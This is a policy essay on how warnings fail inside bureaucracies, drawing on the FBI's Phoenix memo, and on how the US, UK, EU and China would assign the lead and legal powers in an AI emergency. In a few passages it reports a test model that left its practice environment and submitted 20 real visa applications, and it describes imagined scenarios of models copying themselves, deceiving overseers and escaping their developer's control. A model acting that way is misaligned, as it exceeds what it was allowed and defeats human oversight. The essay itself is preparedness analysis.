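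Williams marked the memo "routine" because he had a theory but no specific threat. He expected an answer to take at least a couple of months. He addressed it to eight people, six at headquarters and two in New York. Three of them read it before September 11. The account below uses the inspector general's pseudonyms for most of the people involved.

| Date in 2001 | Event | Days since the previous event |
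|---|---|---|
| July 10 | Williams dates the memo | – |
| July 27 | The Phoenix office uploads it and mails a paper copy | 17 |
| July 30 | A clerk at headquarters assigns it to Ellen, an analyst in the Radical Fundamentalist Unit | 3 |
| August 7 | Jane, an analyst in the Bin Laden unit, agrees to take it over, and Ellen closes the file entry | 8 |
| September 11 | The attacks happen before Jane has returned to it | 35 |

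Ellen read the memo and thought it belonged to the Bin Laden unit. Jane had no time for it and asked for a week. When they spoke again, Jane agreed to take the memo and do some research before anyone acted on it. Ellen could have reassigned the entry in the FBI's computer system to Jane, but she closed it with a note that they would take no action for now. Her unit chief had told staff to close entries promptly, which helped hide that nobody had done the research.

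Jane emailed the memo to Lynn, an analyst in another field office who had worked on one of the people it mentioned, and asked whether anything struck her. Lynn thought it was useful background that didn't affect her work, and never replied. Jane also described the memo briefly to her supervisor, Rob, who didn't read it but agreed that she should do some research first. She wrote a to-do list on a sticky note, attached it to her copy and turned to more urgent threats.

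In New York, an agent called Jay read the memo in August and thought the theory was wrong. He considered the links to bin Laden "tenuous, at best", and knew that many Middle Eastern students learned to fly in the United States. The recommendations were for headquarters, so he didn't tell Williams or headquarters what he thought. Williams didn't call to ask what had happened to his memo.

The theories about incentives explain only part of this. Jane and Ellen thought the evidence was thin and the work would take a long time, and Ellen expected that lawyers would have to consider racial profiling before anyone acted. Neither described being afraid of blame or reluctant to upset anyone. Jane's unit was also flooded with other leads, including dozens a day from the *Cole* bombing. The FBI had a separate division for long-range analysis, but its last analyst on bin Laden had moved to another unit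 in early July. The computer system didn't notify people when a memo was addressed to them, which is partly why no supervisor at headquarters read it.

The six-level example doesn't fit the memo well either. Two analysts decided between themselves what to do with it, so it never reached a second level, and nobody rejected it. For 35 of the 63 days between the memo's date and the attacks, it waited for one overworked person to have time for it.

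### What would have changed the outcome

The 9/11 Commission concluded that better handling of the memo probably wouldn't have uncovered the plot. Williams was mainly worried about bombs on aircraft or sabotage by people with technical training, and had no information about suicide pilots or the September 11 hijackers. But the Commission thought the memo might have led the FBI to take Moussaoui more seriously a month later.

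That possibility matters because some of the missing information about Moussaoui was obtainable. British officials, who had treated the American enquiries as routine, received intelligence on September 13 that he had attended an al Qaeda training camp. The Commission believed that the same information in late August would almost certainly have brought the case intense, high-level attention. So the memo could have helped if it had made headquarters more worried about Moussaoui, if headquarters had then pressed the British harder, and if the British had found the intelligence sooner. Each step is plausible, but all three together are much less likely than any one.

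FBI staff could have met their deadline and still answered too late. The bureau's system gave them 60 days to deal with a request unless the sender set another deadline. Counted from July 27, the 60 days ended on September 25, two weeks after the attacks.

The inspector general concluded that Jane should have sent the memo to the analysis division and shared it with other intelligence agencies, and that Rob should have supervised her more closely. No one had broken any rule, and most of the fault lay with how the FBI managed analysis. After the attacks, the section chief ordered staff to assign such requests to supervisors as well as analysts. This would have helped, but perhaps not much, because the chief of Ellen's unit already reviewed 30 to 45 memos a day. He said he would have sent this one up to the section chief, but he said so after September 11, when its importance was obvious.

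### The case for filtering, and the problem of hindsight

Leaders need subordinates to filter out most reports. Downs returned to this problem in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), and the Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6* cites his rule that the longer the average message, the fewer people an official can hear from. To add false reports to the earlier arithmetic, suppose that 20 of 10,000 reports are true, and that each level passes on 80% of the true ones and 50% of the false ones. Six levels would deliver about 5 true warnings and 156 false ones, while three levels would deliver about 10 true and almost 1,250 false. With three levels, leaders would get twice as many true warnings but eight times as many false ones, and they might well overlook some of the ten.

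Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism chief in 2001, testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more theory among tens of thousands of warnings, and probably hundreds of thousands, according to the *Foresight-and Hindsight* chapter of the 9/11 Commission's final report.

Hindsight makes the true warnings look easier to find than they were. Besides the Phoenix memo, the inspector general described four items in the FBI's files that linked aircraft or students to terrorism. They included an alleged plan to fly a plane loaded with explosives from Libya into the World Trade Center, and a pilot's report of many Middle Eastern men taking flying lessons in Oklahoma. Together with the memo, these items look like an obvious pattern, but FBI staff found them after the attacks. They searched files going back to 1983 for terms such as "flight schools" and "hijackings",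 which nobody knew to search for in July 2001.

The political scientist Richard Betts took this further in a 1978 article, *Analysis, War, and Decision: Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable*. He argued that the evidence before a disaster is usually ambiguous, that leaders often receive a warning but don't believe it, and that each reform creates new problems. For example, if an agency lowers its threshold for raising an alarm, its leaders will see more false alarms and start to discount them. If it appoints someone to argue against the prevailing view, colleagues may treat the objections as a formality.

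Betts is probably right that no procedure can eliminate misses, but procedures still make a difference. It was hard to judge whether Jane should have believed Williams's theory, but noticing that nobody had answered him required no such judgement and no knowledge of what would happen in September.

### When safeguards harden into procedure

Agencies usually respond to a failure by adding rules, and those rules can slow the next warning. Jennifer Pahlka, a fellow at the Niskanen Center think tank, describes how this happens in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (2024). She argues that a sensible, flexible law becomes stricter at each level of government because every office that interprets it would rather be too careful than take the blame.

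Her main example is the US law on federal information security. It offers about 300 controls, from which a software team should choose those that suit its system. In practice, officials often make teams apply all of them. The managers who sign off usually can't tell which controls matter, but they know that nobody will criticise them for requiring too many. The extra work can add months or years, and takes time away from the testing that would make the software safer.

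Pahlka's argument about how government uses technology also applies fairly well to warnings, though she doesn't discuss them. By 2001, people had come to believe the rules on sharing intelligence were stricter than they were on paper. A guideline that staff should try to verify an AI warning before escalating it could easily become a rule that they can't escalate anything without proof. In the Medicare case, Services Australia behaved much as if it had such a rule.

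The Phoenix memo is good evidence against the broader version of Pahlka's argument, because Jane and Ellen had almost complete discretion. No rule required them to tell a supervisor, share the memo or finish the work by a certain date, and the inspector general blamed much of the failure on the lack of such requirements. Pahlka accepts that some constraints are necessary and thinks skilled staff matter more than whether rules are strict or loose. That view also fits this case, since the unit had no long-range analyst.

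If officials apply it too rigidly, a rule that staff need permission before sharing a warning will hold back more and more warnings. A rule that staff must pass a warning on within a day, applied just as rigidly, will send leaders too many. The excess wastes leaders' attention, but it is easier to notice and correct, because leaders can see the reports they don't need but not the ones that never arrive.

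### Evidence from AI agencies

None of these theories, experiments or investigations covered a warning inside an agency that deals with AI, so applying them to CAISI, UK AISI or the EU AI Office means inferring from older and mostly much larger organisations. A small testing institute has fewer levels, which should help, but it sits inside or beneath a large department whose senior staff may know little about AI.

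The Medicare emails are closer to direct evidence, but they don't show why officials waited. They are at least as consistent with confusion about whom to tell as with reluctance to send bad news upward. To determine whether fear, overwork or confusion caused the delay, an investigator would need to interview the people involved, as the inspector general did at the FBI.

### Which remedies would help

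A dissent channel lets staff send a disagreement to senior officials without their supervisor's approval. The US State Department has had one since 1971, mainly for objections to foreign policy. Downs argued that such channels look wasteful but are necessary, because leaders can't otherwise tell how much the normal route distorts information. Dissent channels work best for someone who knows a superior has blocked a warning. Williams had no reason to use one because he thought headquarters was considering his memo.

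Direct access to the top has a similar weakness, because people may not use it. The acting head of the FBI's Minneapolis office could have telephoned Michael Rolince, who ran the international terrorism section and had heard that Minneapolis might call. But the acting head spoke to Rolince's subordinates about Moussaoui and declined to bypass them. Reaching the top also doesn't guarantee action, as Tenet's briefing shows. For AI warnings, direct access would probably work better if agencies limited it to a few specified dangers, such as a stolen model or one that its developer can no longer control, and told staff they were expected to use it.

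Legal protection for officials who report a danger is worth having where they fear for their jobs. It would have made little difference to the Phoenix memo, because Williams faced no threat and the inspector general later praised his initiative. Protection also doesn't address the ordinary reluctance to pass on bad news, which Rosen and Tesser found even when people had nothing obvious to lose.

Leaders could also check what their subordinates filter out. According to Econlib, Tullock suggested that supervisors review work at random and unannounced. Each month, a senior official at an AI agency could read 20 reports that staff had set aside. These reviews would rarely catch an urgent danger in time. But staff who knew about them would have a reason to record their decisions properly, and leaders would learn which kinds of warning never reached them.

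A duty to answer warnings comes closest to fixing what went wrong in 2001. Whoever receives a warning would have to act on it, pass it to a named person, or explain in writing why they did neither, by a fixed date. If nobody answered within two days, the system would automatically send the warning to the next supervisor. Under that rule, Ellen's unit chief would have received the Phoenix memo on about August 1, unless Ellen had answered it or passed it on first. If she had passed it to Jane, Jane would have had her own deadline, and closing the entry without doing any work on it wouldn't have counted as an answer.

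The duty to answer has to be narrow because answers take time. A unit chief who receives 30 to 45 memos a day and spends ten minutes answering each would need five to seven and a half hours. The duty should therefore cover only reports that the sender or a duty officer has marked as warnings, with some check on overuse of the label. An answer can also be wrong. If Jay had been obliged to reply to Williams in August, he would have said that the theory was faulty, and Jane might have dropped the memo. But Williams would have had a chance to argue with Jay.

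## Settling which agency decides

When two analysts in the same agency each think a warning belongs to the other, a shared boss can settle it, but two agencies may have no shared boss below the president. This is true of CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, and CISA, which is part of the Department of Homeland Security.

AI dangers easily cross agency boundaries. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) suggests imagining that an unreleased model has copied itself onto rented cloud computers, then asking who would find out, who would take charge and what legal powers they would need. In the United States, this would be a cyber incident for CISA, a possible crime for the FBI and a technical problem for CAISI. All three would have good reason to get involved, but it isn't obvious which would lead.

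A minor incident described in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) shows how responsibility spreads across agencies. Anthropic asked a model it was testing to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy wouldn't load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. Soon after Anthropic disclosed this in October, the White House told a Defense Department official to design a way for developers to report incidents. The next day, CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published guidance. In an urgent case, one of these bodies would first have had to take charge.

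### Who holds the lead in Washington

As of early December 2026, the lead depends on the type of danger and on the job to be done.

| Body | Job | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Tests models | Can't compel a developer to act |
| CISA | Helps defend government and critical networks | Can order only federal civilian agencies to fix theirs |
| NSA director | Decides which models have advanced enough cyber skills to need special handling | Developers take part voluntarily |
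| Treasury Department | Sets up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws | Companies take part voluntarily |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates agencies and designs incident reporting | Temporary |
| Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission | Enforce the law | Need a possible breach of it |

The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on October 4, comes closest to being the overall lead. The Director of National Intelligence chairs it, and it answers to the president and his chief of staff, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's head of research and engineering, leads its committee on reporting and response. Other committees cover critical infrastructure and law enforcement, according to Channel NewsAsia's *US's AI task force sets path for study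 and reviews*.

The force has mostly coordinated rather than given orders. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that its leaders warned developers they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but that no new laws or rules were discussed at its first meeting. The October guidance is also voluntary. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) says it sets out ten practices for handling incidents while companies train and test their models. Under its charter, the force is meant to strengthen the government's response using existing powers, and officials expect industry to remain mainly responsible for managing risk, according to *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* (Hindustan Times).

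The force may also expire before it has finished dealing with a warning. The charter it adopted on October 15 runs for 120 days, until February 12, 2027. If a closed model showed a dangerous skill in mid-December, the four months before an open-weight model caught up would run until mid-April. The charter allows the White House to extend the force or hand its work to an agency, and the White House would be wise to choose well before February.

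The White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, assigns a lead more firmly, but for a narrower area. It directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop classified tests of cyber ability together. The NSA's director then decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", after consulting several other officials. The order doesn't name CAISI, and gives NIST only a consulting role. It covers only cyber ability, so it doesn't assign anyone the equivalent decision about a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

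Even a single department may need someone to settle conflicts between its offices. The Justice Department announced its own AI task force in November, partly to stop its offices from running conflicting investigations. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), offices should notify the task force before opening an AI case, but only if it asks them to.

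### How a warning would reach the president

Suppose CAISI learns from a developer that the imagined model has copied itself. On paper, the warning goes through NIST to the Commerce Secretary, who can take it to the National Security Council (NSC), where departments coordinate on security. Under the structure Trump set up in January 2025, the NSC works through committees at three levels. Policy coordination committees do the day-to-day work, the Deputies Committee is made up of the departments' second-ranking officials, and the Principals Committee is made up of cabinet members. Each can settle a question or send it to the next level, and the president decides any question the committees don't settle.

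A warning that starts at CISA has a clearer route. A 2016 presidential directive on cyber incidents, PPD-41, divided the work in advance: the FBI would pursue the attacker, the Department of Homeland Security would help the victims, and the Director of National Intelligence's office would supply intelligence. A group under the NSC would handle policy, and the agencies would form a joint team to run the response to a major incident. This division avoids an argument about whether AI makes the incident special. But it assumes there is an attacker to pursue, so the directive is poorly suited to a case where a model has escaped its own developer.

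CAISI's reporting line has recently become less clear. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). CAISI, now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, also has no permanent leader. One director lasted days in April, the next lasted a few months, and the head of NIST is filling in. CAISI's $10 million budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

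The informal line could get a warning to the president's advisers sooner because it bypasses the Commerce Department. Critics worry that political staff might alter or mute the center's findings, while others expect the closer relationship to bring the center more attention and money. A written rule about which findings must go to both the White House and the Commerce Secretary would keep most of the speed and make findings harder to suppress. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June that would establish CAISI in law. The bill would give the center a firmer legal basis, but whoever acts on its findings would still need the authority to do so.

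A warning could therefore reach the president through the NSC, the White House office or the Super Intelligence Force. Having several routes makes a warning less likely to get lost, but it also raises the chance that the president hears conflicting accounts or that each group assumes another is handling it. In an emergency, officials can skip the lower committees, and the president can decide after one phone call. Delay is probably more likely earlier, when staff in one department have to realise that another department needs to know.

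### Five offices and one memo

A proposed response usually needs clearance from several offices before a senior committee considers it. If five offices each take three working days and review it one after another, clearance takes 15 working days, or three weeks. If they all review it at once, clearance takes three working days. Three weeks is 17.5% of a 120-day window.

Any of the five offices might also object. If each has a 90% chance of agreeing the first time, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all five agree is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The proposal would then go back at least once about 41% of the time.

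The extra delay depends on who has to review the revised version. The averages below include no time for rewriting and an assumed three more days for each new review.

| Rule after an objection | Average in sequence | Average in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Only the office that objected reviews it again | 16.7 working days | 4.4 working days |
| All five offices review it again from the start | 20.8 working days | 5.1 working days |

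Parallel review is much faster under either rule, but real offices don't all take three days, and the review lasts as long as the slowest office takes. Offices may also ask for contradictory changes, which someone then has to reconcile. Sequential review still makes sense when one office's answer affects what the next office has to review. For example, there is little point in asking a press office how to announce an order before the lawyers have decided whether it is legal.

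Requiring fewer offices to agree saves time and makes objections less likely. If only two have to agree and the other three receive copies, the chance of first-time agreement rises to 81%. Setting a deadline after which silence counts as consent stops one absent official from holding up everyone else, although some offices will then approve things they never read. Neither change is enough for a ten-hour danger, which needs clearance before the warning arrives.

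### How the UK, the EU and China assign the lead

The UK avoids slow clearance by bringing the relevant people together in COBR, the government's crisis committee, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. The prime minister or another senior minister usually chairs it, and ministers, officials and experts from the affected bodies attend. One department normally leads the response, while COBR settles questions that involve several. COBR has no legal powers of its own, so the ministers present rely on those of their departments.

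Choosing the lead department may be the hard part of responding to an AI crisis. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology houses UK AISI and would be an obvious choice to lead if a model is out of control. But the Home Office has a strong claim if terrorists are using the model, and so does the health department if they are using it to make a disease. It would be better to settle this beforehand in a plan than to have ministers argue about it in COBR.

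The UK's planning system makes that less likely. Its National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have an annual likelihood below 1 in 100,000. It also treats AI more as a long-term influence on other risks than as a possible sudden emergency. Mengesha and colleagues argue that this excludes the hard-to-predict events that advanced AI might cause.

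In the EU it is clearer who deals with a dangerous model, because the AI Office covers all 27 member states. National governments must still handle most of the damage, such as a power cut or an outbreak. The code of practice partly bridges this gap, because under it developers should report serious incidents to both the AI Office and national governments. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the code's shortest reporting deadline is two days, for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers should also estimate when their models might pass the highest level of risk they have defined, which would give officials time to agree on roles.

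China has tried to fit AI into a system it already uses for natural disasters, accidents and epidemics. Its Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases:

1. Prevention and preparedness, which includes writing plans and assigning responsibilities.
2. Monitoring and early warning.
3. Response and rescue.
4. Recovery and reconstruction, including a review of how the response went.

In February 2025 China's new National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area to monitor. In September a national standards committee issued guidelines for companies that run generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and suggest what to do in each phase. Having such a system ready in advance should reduce arguments about who does what.

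But officials with a clear plan for earthquakes may still not know what to do about an AI model. Zhang and colleagues say that China's AI measures mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that much technical work remains. They recommend requiring developers to test for catastrophic dangers and to commit in advance to safety measures at set thresholds. China's system has not yet faced an AI catastrophe, so how quickly it would respond to one is unknown.

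### What the 2024 assessment found

*AI Emergency Preparedness*, by Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), examined how well the US government could detect and respond to three imagined emergencies. In one, an AI system speeds up AI research until its developer loses control of it. In another, a foreign actor steals a powerful model's parameters and uses the model for cyber attacks. In the third, people bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons.

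The loss-of-control scenario shows how unclear responsibility can stop a warning before it reaches government. Tests suggest that the model is close to being able to deceive its overseers reliably. Some employees are alarmed but don't know whom to contact or when officials would take them seriously. Officials know that AI progress could accelerate suddenly, but they prioritize China and criminals who misuse AI. The company keeps using the model because it fears that a less careful competitor will overtake it.

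The federal government has partly followed several of the paper's ten recommendations, but it has not fully closed any of the six gaps below.

| Recommendation in 2024 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency | Open, though the Super Intelligence Force is designing a reporting system |
| Government auditors inside AI companies | Partly closed, because six companies have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 |
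| A unit to prepare for AI emergencies | Partly closed, because the force coordinates agencies but is temporary |
| Plans that say what sets off a response | Partly closed for cyber, where the NSA's threshold leads to voluntary steps |
| Regular drills | Partly closed, because CISA has run exercises with industry |
| Clear responsibilities for each agency | Partly closed for cyber, but still open for biological weapons and loss of control |

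Under a voluntary accord with the White House, the companies will choose and hire their own auditors, according to Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). This is weaker than what Wasil and colleagues proposed, which was government inspectors with privileged access, like those at nuclear plants. An auditor who finds something alarming would still need to know which agency to call.

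Many other governments have similar gaps. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Most had relatively well-prepared institutions, but fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The report also found clear weaknesses in emergency response and cross-border exercises. Its assessment is rough because some plans are secret, but it suggests that governments have been better at creating AI bodies than at connecting them.

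### Planning for what government must be able to do

Every scenario in the 2024 assessment could turn out to be wrong. Influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the resulting plans didn't anticipate a virus that spread through people without symptoms. Mengesha and colleagues therefore propose planning around capabilities, or things a government can do, such as stopping a company from offering a model. Officials would look for capabilities that help in many emergencies, without first agreeing on which is most likely.

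They choose scenarios from four types of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyber attacks. To avoid favouring familiar stories, they describe each type using three either/or features, such as whether the harm is intended, and look for a scenario that fits each of the eight combinations. They then ask whether each capability applies, whether the government could use it in time and whether anything else could replace it. Finally, they score how well each capability would work and how much it might harm others.

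In the pilot, the government usually couldn't use a capability in time unless it had prepared beforehand. Loss of control and concentration of power looked worst, while existing institutions could handle parts of a biological or cyber emergency. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities rated, with no substitute for any of them. If each of those 12 had a 90% chance of being ready, there would be only a 28% chance that all of them were.

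Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked top under nearly every method. The exception was a ranking that counted only capabilities that could stop the crisis by themselves. Mobilising institutions met that test in 4% of scenarios, while restricting a model's deployment met it in 32%. This matters for deciding who should lead, because a committee that brings everyone together is nearly always useful but rarely solves the problem unless one of its members can restrict the model.

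These numbers are only a demonstration. The team rated 13 of its 65 listed capabilities, each no more than twice. It did the ratings itself instead of using a large panel of experts, and says it doesn't hold the results strongly. The method is still promising, partly because governments already do something similar. In 2026 the UK assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities and, for the first time, had people look for weaknesses in the assessment. Adding AI scenarios to that exercise would cost much less than creating a new one.

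### Exercises with public results

CISA has run the best-known government exercises on AI incidents. In June 2024 it gathered more than 50 experts from government and industry in Virginia to discuss a simulated AI incident for four hours. It held a second exercise in San Francisco that September. In January 2025 CISA published a playbook, based on both exercises, that explains what companies should tell the government and what CISA does with the information.

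The playbook is useful for submitting a report, but it gives little indication of how quickly officials could settle who decides. The exercises concerned the security of AI systems, so they also didn't test a case where the model was the attacker. A better drill would begin with an ambiguous email on a Friday afternoon and record the time of every handover until someone accepted responsibility. Outsiders would learn more from those times, published with sensitive details removed, than from a description of the plan.

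### A single lead or a coordinator

A single lead agency gives developers one point of contact and makes it clear to the public who is responsible. It can build expertise and act without consulting other agencies. But it will tend to see every problem as the kind it usually handles. In the Medicare case, cyber security staff treated a warning about an AI model's behaviour as a report about a website. An agency that specialised in AI could make the opposite mistake and overlook a hospital's need for backup power.

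A coordinator can draw on each agency's skills and existing powers, but it depends on agencies to share information and cooperate. Australia already had a National Cyber Security Coordinator when OpenAI's email arrived, but the coordinator didn't hear about it until nine days later. The Super Intelligence Force could have the same problem if its reporting system covers developers but not other federal agencies.

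The best arrangement is probably a default lead agency for the first few days, with a coordinator to settle disputes and reassign the lead if the facts change. The agency that receives a warning would be responsible for it until another agency accepted it in writing. This could leave the wrong agency in charge for a day, which is usually better than having none. Agencies would also have to send the coordinator a copy of each warning immediately, so that the coordinator would see it even if the receiving agency misjudged it.

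The lead agency also needs to know what it may do without asking for approval. Standing authority, granted to an official before a crisis begins, saves the time that case-by-case approval takes. Some people reasonably worry that an agency might use emergency powers too readily or keep a restriction in place after the danger has passed, but this concern applies mostly to actions that are severe or hard to undo. An official could have standing authority to warn other agencies, order the preservation of logs and request a short hold on a release, while longer restrictions would need approval from a minister or the president. The scope and strength of these legal powers vary between countries.

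### Triggers and faulty signals

Agreeing on a trigger in advance lets officials decide what to do before the matter is urgent. In the clearance example, the five offices could spend three weeks agreeing on a trigger in a quiet month, and the response to a later warning would not have to wait for them. They would also argue more honestly, because they wouldn't yet know which company or minister the decision would embarrass.

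The trigger can respond to a faulty signal. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If Soviet rules had required immediate retaliation, the result would have been catastrophic. A rule to check other sensors and wake senior officers would have done little harm. So the more damage a mistaken response would do, the more human judgement should come between the signal and the action.

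Triggers can safely set off stronger measures if those measures expire automatically. In the earlier example, ordering a developer to withdraw a model made sense only if the warning had more than a 33% chance of being true. Suppose a three-day hold does 5 units of harm if the warning is false, missing a real danger does 50, and the hold preserves the chance to act if the warning is true. The threshold then falls to 5/(5 + 50), or about 9%. A report with a 3.5% chance of being true after one check wouldn't justify the hold, but one with a 39% chance after two independent checks would.

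People also change their behaviour when they know where a trigger lies. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted share trading for 15 minutes if a main index fell by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell by 7%. The index hit both limits on two of the first four trading days, apparently in part because investors rushed to sell before trading was halted. Regulators then suspended the rule. An AI developer might respond to a capability threshold by testing less thoroughly or by designing a test that its model would narrowly pass.

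Disagreement about whether a model has crossed a threshold can also delay action. Mengesha and colleagues point out that developers publish different thresholds and that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. Triggers would work better if they were based on facts that officials can check quickly, such as a developer's admission that it can't shut down a model or the appearance of a closed model's parameters on a public website. A test score is more open to dispute, so it should lead to a quick second test by a government body before any stronger action.

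The American threshold for cyber ability is a cautious version of this. If the NSA's director finds that a model has crossed the threshold, the developer can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. That could lengthen a four-month window by up to a month. But the director judges the model without controlling its release, because the developer is free to decline and the June order rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence.

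Officials still need discretion when no trigger covers a danger or when a trigger fires in absurd circumstances. A named duty officer should therefore be able to cancel an automatic step, provided the officer records the reason and a second official reviews it the same day. The step should go ahead if nobody can reach the duty officer.

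## Turning a decision into action

An official who has decided to act still needs a legal power that fits the danger. The quickest powers tend to depend on a company's cooperation or cover only a few organisations, while those that bind every developer usually take years to use. The table compares the main US federal powers and the EU AI Act. The times are rough estimates because agencies have rarely or never used most of these powers on an AI developer.

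| Instrument | Legal trigger | Typical time | Reach over AI developers | Challenge or reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public advice | None | Hours to days | Binds nobody | The agency can correct or withdraw it |
| Voluntary agreement | A company's consent | Days to months | Only companies that agree, and only on what they accept | A company can refuse or leave |
| CISA emergency directive | A substantial threat to the security of federal systems | Hours to days, plus time to comply | Affects developers only as suppliers, since it binds federal civilian agencies | CISA can amend or close it |
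| Export-control letter to one company | A finding that exports risk a prohibited use | Immediate | The named company, but its reach over use of a hosted model is untested | The company can seek a licence, negotiate or sue, and the Commerce Department can lift it |
| Emergency economic powers | A national emergency over a threat largely from abroad | Days to weeks | Dealings that involve a foreign interest, except in "informational materials" | Courts or Congress, and it lapses after a year unless the president renews it |
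| Defense Production Act | A need connected to national defence | Days to weeks | Can put government orders first and require information, but its use to stop a release is untested | Courts, and Congress has to keep renewing the act |
| Interim final rule | "Good cause" to skip prior comment, or an exemption | Binding on publication, after weeks or months of drafting | Everyone the rule describes | Later comments, courts or a new rule |
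| Ordinary rule | A statute that gives the agency authority | One to five years, sometimes more than ten | Everyone the rule describes | Courts, Congress or a new rule |
| Legislation | A vote of both chambers and the president's signature | Months to years | The widest | Courts or a later Congress |
| EU AI Act powers | A suspected breach, or serious concern about a systemic risk | Weeks for a request for information | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with models still in testing in dispute | EU courts |

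Advice works well when its recipients want to fix the problem, as a hospital does when it hears about a dangerous software flaw. A voluntary agreement can go further, but a developer is more likely to accept a costly one if it thinks officials could order the same thing. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI delayed the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model in June 2026 at the government's request. The Commerce Department had already forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that month. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress in July that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal", according to S&P Global (2026).

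### The letter that switched off two models

At 5:21pm on Friday, June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter about Mythos 5, its most advanced model, and Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards for public use. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The Commerce Department let some trusted US organisations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days.

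Officials could move this fast because they used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs an export licence. It requires no public notice or comment. Kessler said it also needed no formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce had often sent such letters to companies selling chips to China, but never one this broad.

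The order also took effect quickly because Anthropic ran the models on its own servers and chose to obey. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. A developer's own servers are a chokepoint, so the objection is much stronger for open-weight models that other people have already downloaded.

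### Whether using a model counts as an export

No court has decided whether Commerce had the authority to send the letter. Export rules cover the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, known as a "deemed export". Giving a foreign employee the model's parameters probably counts. It is less clear whether giving an ordinary user access counts, because the user sends a question over the internet and gets an answer without seeing the parameters.

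Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release. BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to a technology is not a release. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence uses in particular countries, but the letter covered people from every country. In January, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, a step it would hardly have needed if the controls already covered such access.

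Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains a copy on the answers. If people can extract a model's abilities this way, giving them access starts to look like a transfer. But programmers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, and the rules don't treat sharing the finished program as a deemed export. Rozenshtein also suggests that a dangerous answer could itself be controlled technology if someone needs it to build a cyber weapon. That argument would more easily justify blocking certain answers than blocking every foreigner from using the model.

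Legion LegalTech, an American software company, sued on June 23 because its developers in Canada had lost access, according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. Sawicki's *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (2026) reports that the company dropped the case after Commerce lifted the order. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual form of judicial review, so a challenger would mainly have to argue that Commerce violated the Constitution or exceeded its authority under the statute. The next developer to receive a letter might still sue, so officials planning for an emergency shouldn't assume that a second letter would work as smoothly as the first.

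### Limits on emergency powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions after declaring a national emergency, but only if the threat comes at least largely from abroad. The law could cover a foreign group using an American model for attacks, but it would be hard to apply if a model escaped from its developer in California and no foreigner was involved.

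Congress has also barred presidents from using the act to restrict "informational materials", in order to protect the free exchange of ideas. A model's answers arguably count as such materials. One advantage over export rules is that the Treasury has already used the act to cover some cloud services in its sanctions on Russia. Harvard Law Review still considers the act a weaker legal basis than export law for an order like the one Anthropic received.

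The Defense Production Act lets the president collect information from industry and make companies fill national defence orders first. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on the authority to collect information when it required developers to report on their most powerful models. Officials could plausibly use that authority again to demand test results. Stopping a release would be a much bigger step, since Congress designed the act mainly to get things produced.

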